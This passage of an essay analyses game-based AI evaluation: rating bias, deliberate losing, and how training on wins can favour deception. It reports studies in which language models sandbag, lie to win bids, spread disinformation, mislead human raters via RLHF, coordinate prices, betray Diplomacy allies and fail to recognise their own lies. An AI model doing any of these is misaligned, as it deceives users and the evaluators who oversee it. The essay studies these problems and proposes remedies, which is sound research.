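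(king's average score if it always picked this model) − (king's average score at equilibrium),

with the other two strategies unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, where the three choose independently, the best models get a rating of zero and the others a negative one.

A copy of a prompt gives the prompt player no new option. But the game may have many equilibria, and a common way of choosing among them starts by weighting every prompt equally. With one coding prompt and nine identical poetry prompts, poetry would start with 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues devised a measure that groups identical prompts, so poetry starts with 50% regardless of the number of copies.

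The ratings were tested on 17 models and 500 prompts, then up to 500 redundant prompts were added on which the top model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, tended to do badly. After 250 were added, its Elo rank had dropped significantly, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though near-copies changed the ranking only gradually.

Equilibrium ratings don't correct false votes, because they are calculated as if every recorded preference were honest. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge in this test, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own replies. Adding or removing copies of prompts would not reveal that bias.

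Near-identical players cause a similar problem. In the cycle described earlier, B always beats A, C always beats B and A always beats C, so each wins half its games. If C's developer enters eight more versions that play identically, A wins 90% of its games and B only 10%. This could happen innocently, since developers often release several versions of a model. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls a rating clone-invariant if adding copies of one player doesn't change the other players' ratings. Such a rating would leave A and B tied.

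### Why more games don't remove a bias

The average squared error of a measured win rate is

bias² + p(1 − p)/n,

where n is the number of games, p is the win rate that the player's actual behaviour produces, and the bias is the difference between p and the win rate that its skill would produce. Only the second term shrinks with more games. Suppose a player who could win 60% of games throws one in ten of those it would have won. Its win rate falls to 54%, a bias of −6 percentage points.

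| Games | 95% interval if the player wins 54% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% to 64% | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 51% to 57% | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 53% to 55% | 6.0 points |

With 100 games, the interval still includes the correct answer of 60%, but with 10,000 the evaluator would confidently reject it. The first month of *Human or Not?* produced over 10 million guesses, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points if we treat them as independent. That precision doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know how many people were posing as bots.

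Deliberate losing can also put the players in the wrong order, because a player who throws enough games falls behind a weaker one.

Duggan and Levitt's large sample of 32,000 bouts helped them detect rigging only because they could compare bouts in which one wrestler badly needed a win with bouts in which neither did. Adding up each wrestler's wins over the same bouts would not have revealed the rigging.

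### What helps against deliberate losing

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding players for misleading the evaluator. If every win in sumo were worth three places in the rankings, a wrestler on seven wins would have no special reason to buy an eighth. According to the Associated Press' *Badminton reacts to scandal with draw change* (2012), badminton's organisers kept the group stage but added a second draw for the runners-up. BWF's *Mechanics of the Olympic Draw* (2016) explains that in Rio de Janeiro the four group winners went into separate quarters of the knockout draw, and lots decided where the other pairs went. A pair could therefore no longer lose in order to meet a particular opponent.

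Some motive to lose still remains, because group winners play runners-up in the first knockout round. If a very strong pair has finished second in its group, a pair in another group can avoid meeting it in that round by also finishing second. *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (2022) reports a theorem by Vong that a tournament with several stages removes the motive completely only if just the winner of each group advances. Evaluators of AI have less freedom to change the rules, because they test for dangerous abilities so that a high score will have consequences.

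Hiding identities makes collusion and favouritism harder. A player who doesn't recognise an opponent can't easily return a favour, and a voter who can't see which model wrote a reply can't simply vote for a favourite. But a familiar style can reveal the model, and anonymity doesn't stop a player from lowering its own score on purpose. The players in Fauchard and colleagues' games had random four-character names, and the saboteurs still did great damage.

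Evaluators can also look for results that honest play would rarely produce. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to detect patients who fake an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has about a one in 7,000 chance of getting ten or fewer. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The test can't detect someone who holds back but still scores above chance. It also missed the small models in the paper, which responded to an instruction to underperform by favouring certain answer positions. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one such model, Llama-3-8B, gave 58% of its answers in two positions. That pattern is also suspicious, but other models may not show it, and a confused model might also favour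 one position.

In a lying game, even a result below chance doesn't prove that a player wanted to lose. Citizens who vote at random win 47% of five-player Mafia games with one mafioso, but sincere citizens who trust a persuasive mafioso may win far less often. A better test compares the same player with and without a reason to lose. *Propensities Please* does this by adding the warning about removed abilities to only some questions. In Werewolf, an evaluator could play each seed twice and tell the model in only one of the two games that winning will have bad consequences for it. If the model wins less often when told this, it may well be losing on purpose. An unchanged win rate doesn't rule that out, because the model may suspect that every result has consequences and hold back in both games.

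## What happens when players are trained or selected to win?

When players lose on purpose, their win rate understates their skill. Training can cause the opposite problem, where every player tries to win and the win rate rises, but perhaps not because of the skill the evaluator cares about. Once a developer trains or selects models by their game results, those results become the target, so Goodhart's law applies in the strict sense.

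### Why selection favours lies that work

Suppose a developer enters a large population of models in a sales contest against a fixed set of opponents. The models are identical except that some exaggerate. Honest models win 50% of their contests and exaggerators win 55%. After each round, the developer copies the models in proportion to their wins, so the ratio of exaggerators to honest models grows by a factor of

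0.55/0.50 = 1.1.

If exaggerators start as 1% of the population, they make up half of it after about 48 rounds and 99% after about 96. This can happen even if nobody wants the models to exaggerate, and the developer may never notice the cause, because an evaluator would need about 1,560 games with each kind of model to detect a five-point advantage reliably.

Lies sometimes backfire. If a lie adds g to the chance of winning when listeners believe it and subtracts c when they expose it, and they expose a share d of lies, then lying raises the win rate when

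(1 − d)g > dc.

If a lie gains a player 20 percentage points when it goes unexposed and loses 30 when it is exposed, lying helps on average as long as listeners expose fewer than 40% of lies. If exposure doesn't lower the player's score, lying helps on average unless listeners expose every lie.

Selecting for successful lies may suit a test built on Werewolf, but it is a problem when the contest is supposed to find the best product or the most accurate answer. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) calls this reward hacking, which means earning the specified reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage. The paper also cites an experiment showing another form of reward hacking, in which selling agents used strategic guidance from another language model to coordinate their prices.

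### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also adapt to winning by revising its own strategy, without any selection among copies. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models and 50 imaginary contracts. Two models bid for each contract, each with a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say. It also plays an auditor, who knows the profiles and counts false claims but can't influence the client.

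After a session, the bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. The averages below come from the condition in which nobody told the models whether they could lie.

| Average over six models | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |

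All four figures rose for every model. But the models were already lying in most sessions before they revised anything, so the experiment doesn't show honest models becoming dishonest. The number of false claims grew by only a tenth, while wins grew sixfold. The models may have learned to tell better lies, or learned what the client wanted to hear about price and timing.

Players who lied more did not always win more. When the experimenters explicitly allowed deception in single bids, the share of turns with a false claim rose from 48% to 67%, but the win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. In longer sessions, where bidders could challenge each other, one pairing of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Max had a win rate of 80% without explicit permission to lie and 66% with it. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint beats indiscriminate lying. The evidence for this is weak because 50 contracts per condition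 give a margin of error of about 17 points. Also, if both bidders had permission to lie, a lower win rate for one means a higher win rate for the other.

The experimenters also asked some agents to prioritise honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, compared with 46% when it reflected without guidance. However, the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, up from 3.7, although they were concentrated in fewer turns. The paper treats this count as a measure of how intense the rhetoric was, but defines it as the number of deceptive claims. We therefore can't tell how well an honest bidder would have done.

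Strategies that agents developed when told to deceive seemed to transfer better to new contracts. The strategy Qwen developed under such instructions won all nine, while the one it developed under honesty guidance won 67%. If each rate comes from nine results, as the fractions suggest, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that in a population of liars, a rare honest bidder would do worse than the rest. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and they never put an honest bidder into a population of successful liars.

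As a side effect, agents that revised their instructions to deceive more recognised fewer of their own deceptions. Agents that reflected without guidance recognised all of theirs when asked afterwards, while Gemini recognised 67% and Qwen 70% after the revision. A lie count based on the speaker's own reports would therefore have missed nearly a third of the revised agents' deceptions.

### Customers, voters and followers

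In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two messages. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

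GPT-4o checked messages about new items for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Model and task | Win rate against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
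| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Some of the new falsehoods were small. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, but the trained model called it soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

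The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. If the model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test articles, that is about 17 false posts before training and 49 after, too large a difference to be luck. Most of the other increases could be due to chance. For example, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. The abstract also pairs some gains in wins with increases in deception from different training runs, so the rows above are a better guide to how each model's wins and deception changed.

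Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its win rate rose. Qwen's false posts increased by about 3 percentage points, but that can't explain most of its 7.5-point gain in win rate. Even if every extra false post had won all its comparisons instead of half, the win rate would have risen by only about 1.6 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many falsehoods, the audience mostly responded to something else, such as style. The lies may have spread partly because the models were trained to copy the whole winning message, including any false detail that happened to be in it.

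People also found the trained model more persuasive. They chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain wasn't limited to the simulated customers. This doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches.

### Training on human approval

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. The people who read the answers also evaluate them, so a model that becomes more persuasive may mislead the people running the test.

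Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reading questions and programming problems. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The experimenters tried two reward models for the reading task, one built from general chatbot preferences and one from judgements of similar arguments.

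| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong judgements before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In programming, training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model's faulty programs often passed the tests that reviewers wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but had an error that was easier to spot.

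Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training software cut them off after fewer than 500. In a check using GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could only make the answers more persuasive.

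When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and restored the full stories, training on the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made most of the difference. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for approval can encourage models to mislead, but they object that the original experiment doesn't show how much this happens under normal training, because it made honest success almost impossible.

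### Rewarding wins in hidden-role games

Rewarding wins can also teach players very little. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to play six games with hidden roles or hidden information. In one set of experiments, a single model learned while the others stayed fixed, and it received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

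The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, it ended close to where it began. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. The best final result was about 0.63 in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies give players relatively clear evidence about who is on which side.

One likely reason is that a remark's effect can be much easier to detect in a single player's vote than in the result of the game. If one good remark raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, an evaluator would need about 9,800 games with the remark and 9,800 without it to detect the effect reliably. If the same remark raises the chance that a particular player votes for the werewolf from 30% to 50%, about 90 games of each kind are enough. A training algorithm doesn't run significance tests, but the same noise affects its estimates of which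 remarks helped.

Training on wins worked better when winning depended mainly on one skill. In Avalon, a model improved steadily when it always played the Assassin, the evil player who makes the final guess at Merlin's identity. Its messages became shorter, and it often just agreed with the others until the final guess. Its higher win rate is good evidence that it had learned to identify Merlin, but little evidence of how well it could deceive anyone in conversation.

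Zhang and colleagues then rewarded skills that lead to wins, such as identifying hidden roles, coordinating votes and steering the group toward useful decisions. This time they trained every player on the good side together. The good side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

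The earlier experiments trained one player who switched between roles and sides, while these trained a whole team for one side. A team of copies can learn to act together, which one player among strangers can't do, so comparing the two sets of experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

The trained village also did well in 100 games against each of nine other models playing the werewolves. It won 72% of games against Kimi-K2.5 and 96% against Qwen3-4B. It was less successful at naming the werewolves. Its F1 score, which is 1 if a player names every werewolf and nobody else, ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. Coordination may therefore explain many of the wins. Since the trained model filled every seat on the good side, the copies might also have learned habits that only they understand. Putting one trained player in a village of unfamiliar models would test this.

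Influence alone isn't enough to win, because players who are good at moving votes but bad at choosing targets can help to eliminate their own side. In an experiment without further training, Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to infer hidden roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. As the village in Werewolf, it won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% when prompted only to infer roles, 12% when prompted only to plan influence, and 34% with both instructions.

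Raters scored nine-player games to check whether the trained model played better as well as winning more. They didn't know which model had played the village, but they saw everyone's role, the discussion, the votes and the villagers' private reasoning. Their instructions were not to give a high score merely because the village had won.

| Quality, from 1 to 5 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
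| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Correct strategy | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The trained model scored higher overall in 42 of 74 matched pairs of games, lower in 7 and the same in 25. The improvement is clear for everything except human-like play, but all scores stayed below the middle of the scale. Raters could still see who won, so the instruction may not have removed the effect of winning on their scores.

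It is also unclear how many of the 178 ratings came from people. The paper attributes them all to invited human participants, but it also repeats the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, to rule out overlap between the "scalable evaluator" and the opponent. This suggests Qwen3.7-Plus did some of the rating. If it rated all 74 pairs, people contributed only 30 ratings.

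### Winning and keeping promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a mixed case because players need both good tactics and good negotiation. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They make promises in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their word.

Meta's Cicero did very well at Diplomacy in 2022 without being built to lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. One part of the program planned moves, and the language model based its messages on those plans. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, by Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), reports on about two dozen further games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but had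 difficulty with deception and persuasion, so its wins came mainly from strategy.

Language models without such a planning program break many promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared four of them and found average betrayal rates from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, which it describes as more competitive. Four models are too few to establish that betrayal goes with winning. Even if it does, winning may lead to betrayal rather than the reverse. Most models increasingly rated the other players as enemies as they gained territory, which may have given them more reason to break their promises.

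AI Diplomacy let 18 models play one another. On Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* page, its makers report that OpenAI's o3 won by lying to and betraying other players, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Without win rates, these examples don't show how much honesty reduced a model's chances of winning.

A player may break a promise without having lied, because it changed its mind or lost track of what it said. *When Agents Lie* separates these cases from lies in six simpler games by recording each model's private plan, then its public announcement, then its action. In the conditions with the most deception, models had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. But this rate varied with the conditions, even for the same model. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's betrayal rate in Diplomacy to determine how honest it would be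 elsewhere.

### Can the rules make winning depend on the truth?

Debate is an attempt to design a contest in which training players to win also helps people find the truth. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. One model may have to defend a false answer. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge would pick the true answer more often as the debaters improve.

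A debater's win rate doesn't show whether this works. Two equally good debaters who swap sides each win half their debates, whether the judge is always right or guessing. Suppose debater A wins a share t of its debates when defending the true answer and a share f when defending the false one, and defends each equally often. Then

A's win rate = (t + f)/2,

judge's accuracy = 1/2 + (t − f)/2.

Training A to win can raise both t and f, but the judge becomes more accurate only if t rises by more than f. In this example, three kinds of training give A the same win rate against an opponent that hasn't changed:

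| Training | Wins defending the truth | Wins defending a falsehood | A's win rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Helps more with the truth | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Helps equally with both | 85% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Helps more with falsehoods | 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% |

An evaluator should therefore report the judge's accuracy alongside the debaters' win rates and compare it with how well the judge does without a debate.

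Khan, Hughes and colleagues made this comparison in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't, but software showed the judges which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while language-model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, as in the second row of the table.

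Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found more limited benefits in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which also covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer. Debate also helped more than letting the judge answer alone in reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy, though by less than in earlier experiments.

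The 2026 bidding contests show that arguments between rivals may achieve little without these aids. In the longer sessions, bidders could question each other's claims before the client chose. Even when bidders had no explicit permission to lie, between 80% and 92% of sessions contained at least one false claim. Neither bidder could see the other's private profile, so a challenger could point out contradictions but couldn't prove that a claim was false. The client couldn't check the claims either. Both bidders could also be lying at once, unlike in a debate about a question with one right answer.

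Chandna and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although their experiment did not involve debate. Training raised accuracy when both the model and its judge had the full story, but not when one had only part of the story and the other had none of it. Rewarding persuasion is more likely to favour the truth if contestants can find it and the judge can check at least some of their claims.

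Organisers can also make lying expensive. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly diagnosed dishonest agents or tried to change the models, and have neglected the incentives that a marketplace operator controls. For example, suppose an honest bid wins 20% of contracts, while a bid with four false claims wins 37%. If an auditor checks each claim with a probability of 20% and disqualifies anyone caught lying, the dishonest bid survives with a probability of

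0.8⁴ = 0.41,

and its win rate falls to about 15%. Honesty now wins more often, even though the auditor checks only one claim in five. The checks have to be unpredictable, though. If the auditor always checked prices and never deadlines, selection would favour bidders who lied about deadlines, just as the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed the tests that people were likely to write.
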